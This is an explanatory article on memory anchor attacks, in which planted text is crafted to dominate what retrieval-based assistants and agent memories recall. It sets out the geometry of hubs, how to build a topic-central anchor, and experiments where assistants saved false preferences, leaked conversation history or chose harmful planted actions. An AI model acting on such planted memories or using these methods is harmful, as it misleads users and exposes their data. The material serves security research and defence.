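# Memory anchor attacks: planted text that dominates what an AI system recalls

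## How AI systems look up stored text, and where an attacker can plant it

A memory anchor attack targets AI systems that answer questions by looking up stored text. The attacker writes a passage that the system will retrieve for many questions on a topic, then plants it in the text the system searches so that it influences the answers. The target is usually an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The stored text can be a company's documents, the web, or notes from earlier conversations.

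*Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's threat model from the security company Forcepoint, gives a travel example involving an assistant that can browse the web and save notes. An attacker publishes a page about travel disruption, designed to rank well in searches. A paragraph near the bottom, hidden from human readers, presents an unknown agency as the official one for emergency bookings. The assistant's browser tool reduces the page to plain text, including the hidden paragraph, and the assistant saves the agency as a trusted preference. A month later, the airline cancels the user's flight. When the user asks what to do, the assistant looks up its notes on travel and recommends the attacker's agency.

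Faizan made this case up, but other researchers have got its parts to work. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, built a travel chatbot on Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform and sent it to a malicious web page (*When AI Remembers Too Much*, 2025). Hidden text on the page got into the summary that Bedrock writes at the end of a session. Bedrock loaded that summary into later sessions, and the chatbot quietly sent the user's conversation history to an outside server. The team had left Amazon's prompt-attack filter off, and Amazon says that switching it on gives effective protection. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports a result closer to the false preference in Faizan's story. After summarising a local news article that contained one planted line, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line as the user's own preference in every episode.

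### How the lookup works

An AI system's store is the collection of text it can look up. A store usually holds far more than fits in a model's prompt, so a search program picks out a few records and pastes them into the prompt with the user's question. A record might be a one-line note or a passage cut from a longer document. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

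Most of these search programs compare meanings. A neural network turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. It does the same to the question. That is how a question about a cancelled flight can find a note about emergency bookings even though the two share hardly a word. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

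cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of the record. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. The bottom cancels out their lengths, so the result depends only on the angle between them. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The program then returns the k highest-scoring records, where k is a small number the developer picks. This method, called top-k retrieval, does not check whether a record is true or who wrote it. A record must rank in the top k to get into the prompt, and a few records, known as hubs, do so for far more queries than average.

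Keyword matching is the older method. It scores a record by the words it shares with the query and usually gives rare words more weight, which makes it good at names and error codes. BM25 is the standard formula. Hybrid search combines keywords with embeddings. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, set out the version in MemoryOS, a memory system that groups past exchanges by topic and scores the match with a topic as

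score = λ × (cosine similarity) + (1 − λ) × (keyword overlap)

with λ between 0 and 1. Other systems merge two finished rankings. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on stored memories, combines BM25 with embeddings through reciprocal-rank fusion, which gives each record points for how high it stands in each list and adds them up.

Combining embeddings with keyword overlap may not make a memory system harder to fool than using embeddings alone. *MemPoison* compared the two methods on Mem0, a widely used memory system, and found that embeddings alone gave less corruption than the hybrid in all six settings, and better accuracy on clean tasks. That is one benchmark on one system, so it hardly settles the matter. A hybrid could fail to help because an attacker can write for both signals at once. Tian and colleagues do this with on-topic prose for the embedding and topic keywords for the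 overlap score.

Some systems add reranking, in which a slower model reads the question together with each of the top candidates and reorders them. A planted record must then rank well in both the initial search and the reranking, but both steps favor relevant text, including a planted record written about the topic.

### Three ways to keep notes

An assistant's memory changes as a by-product of conversation, which gives an outsider more chances to affect it than a document collection, which changes when somebody uploads a file. Products handle these changes to memory in three common ways.

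Some assistants save notes with a tool. Anthropic's documentation for Claude describes a memory directory that Claude checks before starting a task. Claude requests a file operation, the developer's application carries it out, and the notes are available in the next conversation. This is vulnerable to attack because the model may have just read an untrusted web page when it decides what to save.

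In other systems, a separate program watches the conversation and extracts notes from it. Mem0 and the session summary in Bedrock both work this way. ChatGPT has used both "saved memories" that the user asked for and insights that it gathers from past chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* describes the background process that gathers these insights, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) points out that extraction has a drawback for defenders, because it starts only after the system has taken in the hostile text.

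The simplest design puts all the notes into every prompt, so nothing has to be retrieved. An attacker gains nothing by wording a planted record to suit the search program, because the record appears in every prompt whether or not it is relevant. The attack's success depends instead on salience, which is how strongly the record influences the answer compared with the other text in the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues give ChatGPT as their example of this design, but that may be out of date. OpenAI dates saved memories to 2024, a combination of saved memories and dreaming to 2025, and Dreaming V3 to 2026.

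Products mix these designs, since what writes the notes and how the model later receives them are separate choices. Bedrock, for example, uses a separate program to write the summary, then loads it into the prompt of later sessions.

### Write, retrieve, use

Whatever the design, an attack has to get through the same stages.

An attacker must first get the planted text into the store. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, sort the routes by what the attacker can reach. Some attackers can write to the store directly. Others can only chat with the assistant and hope that it saves what they typed. A third group never touches the system but influences something it will read. Faizan lists everyday office material of this kind, such as shared documents, support tickets, email footers, chat messages, PDFs with hidden text and knowledge-base articles.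 Uploading a file is enough to plant text in a document collection, but for an assistant's memory, a model has to select the text for saving and may shorten or reword it.

Next, a query must retrieve the record, perhaps days or months later, when it competes with everything added to the store since. Finally, the model has to use the record, which appears in the prompt beside the user's question and the other search results. The model may follow it, ignore it, or detect that it is suspicious.

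Each stage has its own rate. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the planted content reaches the store. The retrieval rate is the share of relevant later queries that return it. The use rate is the share of those retrievals in which the answer or action follows it. Take some invented numbers: a write rate of 0.9, a retrieval rate of 0.5 and a use rate of 0.6. If the attacker makes 100 attempts, each followed by one relevant question, 90 records get saved, 45 of them come back, and 27 sway the answer:

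0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27

The rates can be multiplied because each is conditional on the stage before. The use rate of 0.6 counts only cases in which the record had already been retrieved. Quoting the 90% alone overstates this attack's success rate more than threefold. If the use rate were 0.05 and the 90% stayed the same, the attack would succeed about 2% of the time.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by planting one instruction in something an assistant read during its first task, then tracing that instruction through later, ordinary tasks. A-MEM, which stores linked notes, saved at least part of the planted content in 98.9% of runs, and Graphiti, which stores a graph of facts, did so in 98.4%. Despite these similar storage rates, A-MEM returned the planted content in 89.8% of later tasks and Graphiti in only 33.4%. In one banking run that the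 team inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its search returns extracted facts instead of whole episodes, and the facts it returned left out the instruction.

Once the content was in the prompt, the assistant acted on it about equally often with either system, in 23.4% of cases for A-MEM and 23.2% for Graphiti. So the attack succeeded in 21.0% of later tasks with A-MEM and 7.8% with Graphiti, and nearly all of that gap comes from retrieval. (The retrieval rates in *MemoryDojo* cover every run, including those in which nothing got saved. They already contain the write failures, and multiplying by the write rate again would count those twice.)

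The success rate also depends on whether tasks or runs are counted. With A-MEM, the attack succeeded in 21.0% of later tasks, but it succeeded at least once in 45.7% of runs. The per-run rate matters more for an instruction that leaks a password, since one success is enough, while the per-task rate is probably more informative for a biased product recommendation.

High rates at later stages can also obscure a low write rate. Pulipaka and colleagues tested planted memories meant to change what an assistant does with its tools. When a separate program wrote the notes, only 5.5% of attempts got the memory saved. For later tasks on a related subject, the retrieval rate was 94%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on a retrieved memory 60% of the time. Multiplying these rates (0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60) gives about 3%. The lowest end-to-end rate the paper reports for such tasks is 3.0%.

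These rates are easy to mix up. The introduction to *Hidden in Memory* gives 60–89% as the rate at which planted memories are retrieved in tool-using tasks, but the paper's results give that range as the rate at which they are used. The retrieval rate in the results is 94–98%, at least when the task is related to the memory. An "end-to-end success" rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stages it covers. In some experiments, the researchers place the record in the store themselves, so the figure doesn't include the write stage.

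### What counts as a memory anchor

A planted record is any text that an attacker has got into the store. A memory anchor is a planted record, or part of one, written so that many queries on a chosen topic retrieve it. The word "anchor" comes from Tian and colleagues, whose planted text has two parts. The anchor is full of the topic's vocabulary, which gets the record retrieved, and an attached command steers the model once the record is in the prompt. For a broad topic such as health, their anchor lists common complaints and treatments. This moves its embedding towards the middle of the topic, and so closer to questions the attacker has never seen.

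These attacks have no settled name, and the terms in use differ slightly in meaning. Microsoft (2026), which has reported on attempts to do this for profit, uses "AI Memory Poisoning" for any unauthorised instruction or false fact that an outsider gets into an assistant's memory. Pulipaka and colleagues use "sleeper memory poisoning". Researchers who study document collections usually call it "corpus poisoning", and the mathematics is studied under the name "hubness". Much memory poisoning doesn't try to make the planted text outrank other text in retrieval, and hubs also occur in stores that nobody has attacked.

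Memory anchors overlap with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. Ordinary prompt injection ends with the session. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to some address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of its prompt. Attackers often use prompt injection to plant a record in memory, but a memory anchor doesn't have to contain an instruction. It can be a false statement about which travel agency the company uses.

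Unlike memory anchors, some attacks rely on a secret trigger phrase. AgentPoison, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, places malicious records directly in the store and optimises a string of words that makes the search program return them. The records are meant to be returned only when that string appears in the query. A memory anchor has to work on questions that ordinary users ask in their own words, which is harder because people phrase the same worry in many ways. MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues (2025) that gets its records saved through normal conversation, falls between the two because, as Tian and colleagues describe it, the victim's query must contain a specific term. An auditor who asks a store enough ordinary questions about travel has a fair chance of finding a travel anchor, but would probably never set off a secret trigger that way.

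An attacker can also plant text in the data that developers use to train a model, instead of in a store that the model searches. In a study published in October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a small number of poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Gibberish is a mild harm, and the study left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Unlike a memory anchor, this poison ends up in the model's weights, so no search has to find it and an auditor has no record to look up or delete. But the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect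 the text and train on it, whereas a note in an assistant's memory can take effect in the next conversation.

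## Why one record can be the nearest match for many queries

A travel anchor has to be retrieved for questions about cancelled flights, hotel refunds and other things people ask before a trip, even though those questions have different embeddings. One record can match them all because of the geometry of spaces with hundreds of dimensions. The same geometry produces hubs, which are records that are the nearest match for many queries, even in stores that nobody has attacked.

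### Hubs without an attacker

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) measured this by listing the k nearest neighbours of each point in a set and counting how many of those lists contain a given point x. They call this count N_k(x). Every list has k places, so the average count is always k, and if some points have very high counts, others must have counts below k.

In one experiment, researchers scattered 10,000 points at random in a cube, listed each point's five nearest neighbors, and counted how many lists each point appeared in. In three dimensions, the counts varied about as much as chance would predict. As the researchers added dimensions, a few points began to take most of the places in the lists. The skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetric spread and grows as a few values rise far above the rest, went from 0.12 in three dimensions to 1.54 in 20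 and 5.45 in 100. For points drawn from a bell curve, it reached 19.21 in 100 dimensions, where some points appeared in hundreds of lists.

The hubs were the points closest to the mean of the data. In high dimensions, nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the mean, but a few lie slightly closer, and those are also slightly closer, on average, to everything else. Radovanović and colleagues proved that for bell-curve data this advantage eventually grows with every added dimension. Real data tends to form clusters, and its hubs lie near the cluster centres. The effect is also weaker in real data because many of the dimensions carry overlapping information. Across 50 real data sets, skewness correlated more strongly with the number of directions in which the data really varied (0.80) than with the raw number of dimensions (0.62).

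Their one clear exception was bell-curve data compared by cosine similarity, which produced no hubs. Those points spread equally in every direction from the origin, so no direction is more central than another. Text embeddings, by contrast, usually bunch together in some directions.

*HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case from text search. It ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a standard collection of web passages, and took the top 10 results for each query. With one embedding method, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any top 10. Some of this was unavoidable, because the queries had only 69,800 result places between them, so at least 30% of the passages had to miss. The paper also argues for a different method and presents this one as the bad case. Still, about 2,550 passages filled all those places, an average of 27 each.

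Attackers can build hubs that are the top match for far more queries than natural hubs are. In an image-search test from *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), the most common natural hub ranked first for 102 of 25,000 queries, while a crafted one ranked first for more than 21,000.

### Where the best anchor lies

Suppose an attacker has collected n sample questions on a topic. Call their embeddings q₁ to qₙ, each scaled to length 1, and call their mean m. The attacker wants the embedding a, also of length 1, with the highest total cosine similarity to the questions:

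a · q₁ + a · q₂ + … + a · qₙ = n (a · m)

The questions determine m, so the attacker can only change the angle between a and m. The total is highest when a points in the same direction as m, so the best anchor is the mean of the question vectors scaled to length 1, or m / ‖m‖. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, derive the same target for their attack on search systems.

To see how good this anchor is, suppose every pair of questions has the same similarity c. The squared length of the mean is the average of all n² products between questions. In n of those products a question meets itself and gives 1, and the rest give c, so

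‖m‖² = c + (1 − c)/n

The anchor's similarity to each sample question equals ‖m‖. As the number of questions grows, the second term approaches zero and the similarity approaches √c. Since c lies between 0 and 1, √c is larger than c.

If the cosine similarity between any two questions is c = 0.36, the anchor scores 0.60 against each question. An average record on the topic scores 0.36 if it is about as far from the questions as they are from one another. The anchor is 53 degrees from every question, while the questions are 69 degrees from one another.

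An attacker can build the anchor from questions similar to the victim's, without knowing the exact ones. With 10 sample questions, the anchor scores 0.65 against those ten and 0.55 against a new question of the same kind. With 100, the scores are 0.61 and 0.59, so collecting more would help little. The samples should be questions rather than documents. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found that the two occupy somewhat different regions of the vector space, which they attribute to questions having a fairly fixed form.

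Li and colleagues also measured how much more similar a central vector is to queries than the average record is in real embeddings. In the formula above, this advantage is √c − c, which is at most 0.25 and is 0.24 in the example. They measured 0.23 to 0.24 with three embedding models on HotpotQA, a question-answering collection, using the stored records as queries. That is consistent with c = 0.36, although c = 0.16 would give the same gap. They found hardly any real records near the centre, presumably because most passages are about a specific topic.

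Raw similarity scores mean different things in different models. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared search queries with unrelated statements, the average cosine similarity was 0.02 in the model MiniLM and 0.69 in E5. So unrelated text often doesn't score near 0, and a score of 0.60 could be high in MiniLM even though it is below E5's average for unrelated text. Models like E5, which squeeze all text into a narrow range of directions, were easier to attack in their tests. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that an attacker needs fewer passages to cover a narrow range, but they did not establish the cause.

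A single anchor is less close to the questions when they cover a wider topic. If the questions are so varied that c is only 0.04, the best single anchor scores 0.20. An attacker who can plant several records can raise the scores by grouping similar questions and writing one record to match the mean of each group. A topic with c = 0.16 gives one anchor a score of 0.40, but if it splits into subtopics with c = 0.36, each subtopic's anchor scores 0.60 on its own questions.

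### Crowding by genuine records

The anchor is retrieved only if it scores among the top k records, so beating the average record isn't enough. If someone asks how to claim compensation for a cancelled flight and the store has a page on exactly that, the page might score 0.80 and the anchor 0.60. With k = 5, the anchor is still retrieved unless at least five records score above 0.60.

Whether the anchor is retrieved therefore depends heavily on how many records it competes with. Suppose the scores of on-topic records follow a bell curve around 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.08 (an invented figure). The anchor's 0.60 is then three standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.135% of records beat it. In a store with 1,000 records on the topic, one or two score higher, so the anchor makes the top five. With 10,000 records, 13 or 14 score higher, and it misses. The anchor probably ranks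 lower in real stores, because people write documents to answer questions, which puts more records at the high end than a bell curve would.

Li and colleagues saw the same decline in real embeddings. In stores of 100 to 100,000 records, they measured the share of records that were closer to the store's centre than to any other record. The share was high in small stores and fell as the stores grew. When they divided each store into clusters of about 100 records and used each cluster's own centre, the share stayed above 0.74 under cosine similarity at every store size. An attacker would have to plant about 1,000 records, one for each cluster, to exploit this across a store of 100,000. An attacker targeting one topic would need to plant records only in the clusters that cover it.

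Anchors should work best in stores with few records on a topic, such as an assistant's memory with three notes about travel, rather than an airline's help centre with thousands of pages. They should also work best on vague questions. "Any advice for my trip?" lies near the middle of the topic, which raises the anchor's score, and no genuine record answers it precisely. A question about the refund deadline on one airline's cheapest fare lies further from the middle and closer to whichever page states the deadline.

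Crowding can also happen between topics. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) argues that records on popular topics fill the shortlist and push out records on niche ones. A large number of records about flights might push an anchor about visas off the shortlist, even if few other records are about visas.

### From a vector to a text

Calculating the mean of some embeddings is easy, but finding a text whose embedding is close to that mean is hard. Most systems compute embeddings themselves, so the attacker can supply only the text. No formula converts a target embedding back into text, and an attacker can't adjust a text by a tiny amount as one can a number, because the smallest change is to swap one piece of a word for another. Li and colleagues point out that some developers download datasets with the embeddings already calculated, which lets an attacker avoid this problem by pairing any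 text with any vector.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's method, GASLITE, searches for the text by trial and error. It keeps the attacker's message unchanged and adds 100 tokens (word pieces) of filler after it. At each step, it uses the embedding model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would bring the whole passage closer to the target, tries the promising ones and keeps the best. This requires a copy of the model, which is easy to get for the many open models. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested the exact mean vectors, as if texts matching them perfectly existed, to measure how much less successful the real texts were. On every model they compared, the real texts achieved most of the exact vectors' success.

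The filler usually reads as nonsense, though researchers could make it more fluent and keep most of the effect. A document collection may store the filler word for word, but a memory system that rewrites notes before saving them would probably remove its effect. An attacker therefore has good reason to use ordinary prose, as Tian and colleagues did with their list of common complaints and treatments.

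Ordinary prose can also exploit biases in embedding models. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found that these models favour short documents and those with early mentions, repeated names and the query's exact words, even over documents that contain the answer. A broad anchor can't exploit all of these biases at once, because each added subtopic makes it longer.

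An anchor aimed at keyword search has to contain the words people will type, because keyword search has no central point that is close to many queries. BM25, a common keyword-ranking method, gives more weight to words that appear in fewer records. In a store of travel records, a common word such as "flight" can match many travel questions but adds little to the anchor's score. The name of one airline adds more but matches fewer questions.

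In the experiments in *T-Retrievability* (2025), BM25 passes its top 100 documents to a reranker. An anchor in that setup first has to reach only the top 100, which is much easier than reaching the top five. But the reranker compares the anchor with each question separately, so the anchor no longer has one position that is close to all of them. It has to look like a good answer to each question, and a general passage about travel may not.

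### When relevance is only part of the score

Some memory systems rank notes by more than their closeness to the query. The best-known formula comes from Park and colleagues' *Generative Agents* (2023), which filled a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character retrieves memories by

score = relevance + recency + importance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each memory when the memory is created. Tidying a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8. The system then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

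A record that sounds important can use this to outrank a more relevant one. Suppose a planted note claims to be an urgent safety rule for all travel, and a genuine note gives the user's airline. Both are equally recent:

| Record | Relevance | Recency | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted safety rule | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| Genuine airline note | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.60 |

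The planted note would rank first with any relevance above 0.10. To reverse the order, the developer would have to give relevance more than 3.5 times the weight of the other two. The scoring is vulnerable because the model rates importance only from the text, which the attacker wrote.

Each retrieval resets a memory's recency score, so a planted note that comes up for many questions keeps a high score. Without retrieval, the score before rescaling falls to 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after 30 days, which would make a note about cancelled flights less likely to be recalled if the first cancellation came a month after it was planted.

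Researchers still use this kind of score. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, adds recency and importance to a match on keywords, meaning or location, and *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) has a language model estimate importance. These systems simulate people, so they are weak evidence of how commercial assistants rank their notes.

### Measuring how easily people reach a record

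N_k uses the stored items themselves as queries. What matters in a working system is what people ask, and how often. Azzopardi and Vinay proposed a measure for this in *Retrievability* (2008), long before anyone connected search to chatbots. They borrowed the idea from transport planning, where planners ask how easily people can reach a place. The retrievability of a document d is

r(d) = Σ o(q) × f(q, d)

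The sum runs over all queries q, and o(q) is the weight of each query, such as the number of people who typed it. In the simplest version, f(q, d) is 1 if the document ranks within a chosen cutoff and 0 otherwise. If the cutoff is 5, a page on hotel refunds that makes the top five for one query typed by 40 people scores 40. An anchor that makes the top five for six queries typed by a total of 300 people scores 300.

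Researchers often use the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality in economics, to summarize how unevenly documents in a whole collection are retrieved. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) explains that 0 means every document is equally retrievable and 1 means a single document gets all the retrievals. One planted record in a million would barely change the coefficient, so it can't be used to spot that record. The scores of individual records are more informative, especially within a topic. If 200 of 10,000 queries concern travel and an anchor comes up for 150 of them, it appears in the results for 1.5% of all queries but 75% of travel queries. *T-Retrievability* measures exposure by topic to judge fairness, and Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, count retrievals by topic to look for planted hubs.

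### Retrieval is not use

Similarity scores can help predict which records reach the prompt, but not what the model will do with them. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application, along with ten planted passages that disparaged Harry, and asked 20 questions about how the books present him. At least one planted passage was retrieved for 13 questions (65%), but only 7 answers (35%) turned negative. If all seven came from questions that retrieved a planted passage, the model followed the planted text in 54% of those cases. The model was GPT-4o-mini. With the same similarity scores, another model could have followed the planted text in all 13 cases or in none.

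## Experiments in which the attacker writes directly to the store

The simplest way to test a planted record is to put it in the store by hand, run some queries and look at what the search returns. These experiments can show that a planted text dominates the search rankings, but they assume that the attacker can already write to the store, so the write rate is 100% by design. Many also give the attacker a copy of the embedding model.

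Four experiments from 2023 and 2024 differ mainly in how many queries the attacker targets. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to make a few passages come up for any question. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang and colleagues did the same with images and also built hubs for single topics. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) targeted one question at a time. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) made the planted text come up when the user's request contained a particular phrase.

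| Experiment | Aim | Store | Planted | Attacker's knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Every query | 2.7 million Wikipedia passages | 1 to 500 | Embedding model, 132,803 sample questions | With 500 passages, one or more in the top 20 for at least half of new questions, on all five models |
| *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* | Every query | 5,000 images | 1 | Embedding model, 100 sample captions | Ranked first for 85% of 25,000 captions |
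| *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* | One topic | 5,000 images | 1 | Embedding model, captions on the topic | Ranked first for 29% or 100% of the topic's captions, depending on how the topic was defined |
| Zou and colleagues | One question | 2.7 to 21 million texts | 5 per question | The question | Attacker's answer given to 91–100% of questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Requests with a trigger phrase | 700 to 23,000 records | 2 to 20 | Embedding model | Only planted records returned for 81% of requests |

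Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests, so the percentages describe older systems. The differences between the aims still matter, because a memory anchor targets a topic, while most of the evidence is about attacks with other aims.

### Every query

Zhong and colleagues start with a random passage and swap its tokens over 5,000 steps, much as GASLITE does. To make several passages, they build one for each group of similar questions.

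A single 50-token passage reached the top 20 results for 84% of new questions, but only with an embedding model called Contriever. It did so for 0.5% of questions with a version of Contriever that had extra training on search data, and for 1% or less with the other three models. With those three, 50 passages reached the top 20 for 19% to 34% of questions. Reaching it for half the questions took 500 passages, which is still less than 0.02% of the collection.

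Much of Contriever's weakness came from the way the system scored similarity. It used the dot product, which is cosine similarity without dividing by the embeddings' lengths, so a passage with a very long embedding can score highly on almost any question. The planted passages had unusually long embeddings. With 50 of them in the store, switching to cosine similarity cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0%. It also reduced the share of questions for which the search found the right passage from 56.7% to 49.8%. But Zhong and colleagues had built these passages for the dot product, so the test doesn't show that cosine similarity is safe. The method Ben-Tov and Sharif published a year later optimizes the embedding's direction rather than its length, and the image hubs also worked under cosine similarity.

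The attack depends more on matching the target's embedding model than on matching its collection. Passages built from Wikipedia questions also reached the top 20 for 94% of questions about a collection of 57,638 financial documents. They worked less than 0.5% of the time on a closely related embedding model and never on unrelated models or BM25. The attacker also needs sample questions, and *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the original method assumes the attacker has a complete training set of them.

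These passages are easy to spot because they read as strings of unrelated words. GPT-2, a small early language model, could distinguish them from genuine passages almost perfectly. They also have little effect on the model's answers. When Zou and colleagues planted such passages in a question-answering system, they filled 99% of the places in the search results, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. An attacker can begin the passage with a readable message, but one passage written that way was returned for only 11.7% of questions, compared with 84% without the message.

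Images are easier to turn into hubs, because an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Zhang and colleagues altered one image slightly until its embedding lay close to the mean embedding of 100 captions. The correct image ranked first for 48% of captions before the attack and 11% afterwards. It ranked in the top ten for 81% before and 80% afterwards, because one planted item takes only one place. A chatbot that reads the top ten results would usually still get the genuine item as well.

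A second reason to be careful about applying the 85% to text is that image models tend to place pictures and captions in separate regions, so a genuine image isn't very close even to its own caption. Their similarity averaged 0.31, while the hub's similarity to all captions averaged 0.39. In a test with images as queries and 200 bird photos in the store, the hub ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the model, though it made the top ten for 67% to 91%. Searching text with text is probably closer to this image-to-image case.

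A hub that matches every query can also be detected because it scores highly on so many of them. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that scores highly on too many of them. This cut the rate at which the hub ranked first from 85% to 0%. A version that needs less computation was less effective, leaving the hub in the top ten for 45% of captions.

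### One topic

The same defence had little effect on hubs aimed at a topic. Zhang and colleagues defined a topic either as every caption containing a chosen word, such as "cars", or as a cluster of captions with similar embeddings, which might cover both mountain climbing and camping.

| Topic defined by | First for captions on the topic | First with the defence on | In the top ten for unrelated captions |
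|---|---|---|---|
| A shared word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 0.7% |
| A cluster of embeddings | 100% | 95.3% | 18.4% |

The defence fails because its bank holds typical queries, few of which are about any one topic. The word hubs rarely came up outside their topic, but captions that share a word can be about quite different things, so one image couldn't be close to all of them. The cluster hubs ranked first every time, but they came up outside their topic far more often than the word hubs did.

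The 100% figure overstates how well the hubs work, because the clusters were small (1,000 clusters for 25,000 captions, or about 25 each) and the hubs were apparently tested on the same captions used to build them. A fairer test built the hubs from sample captions in other datasets. Cluster hubs then ranked first for 72% to 97% of the target captions in their cluster, while hubs meant for every query ranked first for only 5% to 36%. An attacker who has to guess how people will phrase their queries seems better off targeting one topic.

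However, the questions in an embedding cluster don't always share a topic. When Zhong and colleagues sorted real questions this way, one group was mostly about basketball. Another contained questions about lakes, judges, local governments and an earthquake, which had little in common except that they all began with "how". A passage built for that group would come up for people asking about unrelated subjects.

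### One question

If the attacker knows the question, almost all of this difficulty goes away. Zou and colleagues split each planted text into two parts. The first part gets the text retrieved. When the attacker knows nothing about the search program, this part is the question, copied word for word. The second part is a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that states a false answer as fact, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. GPT-4 usually needed only one to three attempts to write a passage that misled a model when the passage was the only text in the prompt.

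They tested each part separately, planting five texts for each of 100 questions in the store of 2.7 million. The system put the top five results in the prompt:

| Planted text | Share of the top five results | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, the false passage alone took 99% of the places in the search results and produced the attacker's answer every time. So an ordinary false statement on the right subject can rank highly without special wording to attract the retriever. Giving the attacker a copy of the retriever made little difference. The attack succeeded on 90% to 97% of questions across the three main collections with the copy, and on 91% to 99% without it.

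The attack tolerates some rewording. When GPT-4 paraphrased the questions before the search, success fell from 97% to 87% in the 2.7-million-text store. It fell further, to between 52% and 72%, with an agent that works in steps and writes its own searches. Neither test comes close to covering a topic. An attacker would have to plant five thousand texts to cover a thousand questions this way.

These texts are hard to detect by their wording because both parts are normal English. A filter for improbable wording could catch most of them only by also rejecting a large share of genuine texts. An auditor also has to ask about the right subject before the text comes up. But a text that opens with somebody's exact question and then answers it is odd, and *InceptionRAG* (2026) argues that putting the whole answer in one document tied to the query leaves traces that a filter can detect, such as conflicts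 with the surrounding text.

### A trigger phrase

Chen and colleagues choose a trigger phrase that will appear in the request, so they don't need to know the rest of it in advance. Their targets are agents that look up past tasks and copy the solutions. Each planted record pairs an ordinary request containing the trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as telling a self-driving car to stop suddenly. A search program adjusts the phrase until requests containing it land in a tight cluster, far from normal requests. The planted records are then the only ones nearby, so the agent is likely to retrieve them.

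This makes the planted records easy to retrieve and hard to notice. A single planted record was enough for a 62% retrieval rate, and accuracy on requests without the phrase fell by less than 1% on average. The phrase also worked on other embedding models, including one from OpenAI that outsiders can use but not inspect. But the attack requires someone to get the phrase into the user's request.

The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but that is the retrieval rate. When retrieval succeeded, the agents chose the planted action 59% of the time. The end-to-end rate is 63%, which is hard to interpret. For a healthcare agent running on Llama 3, the planted action appeared in 7.7% of cases where retrieval succeeded, yet the end-to-end rate was 68.9%. That agent got 33% of tasks right without an attack, so some of its ordinary failures may have counted as successes for the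 attacker.

Store size mattered here too. The healthcare agent originally had four stored examples, and nearly every attack Chen and colleagues tried on it worked. They added 700 more examples to make the test harder. An assistant with a few saved notes is much more like the original agent than the expanded one.

### Re-tests on newer search systems

The systems in the early experiments mostly searched short, whole texts with a single embedding model. Current systems usually cut long documents into chunks, and many add reranking or keyword search. In re-tests from 2026, these steps stopped many of the older attacks until the attacker adapted.

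*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question remains in its best chunk. At a chunk size of 128, the median for documents made with the PoisonedRAG method was 32%. Rerankers reliably promoted a chunk only when it kept about 70% or more, and none of the documents reached that level. Nie and colleagues then wrote documents in which each chunk answers the question by itself, and these kept 81%. This method requires more knowledge, because the attacker needs either an open model similar to the victim's reranker or a way to see the reranker's scores.

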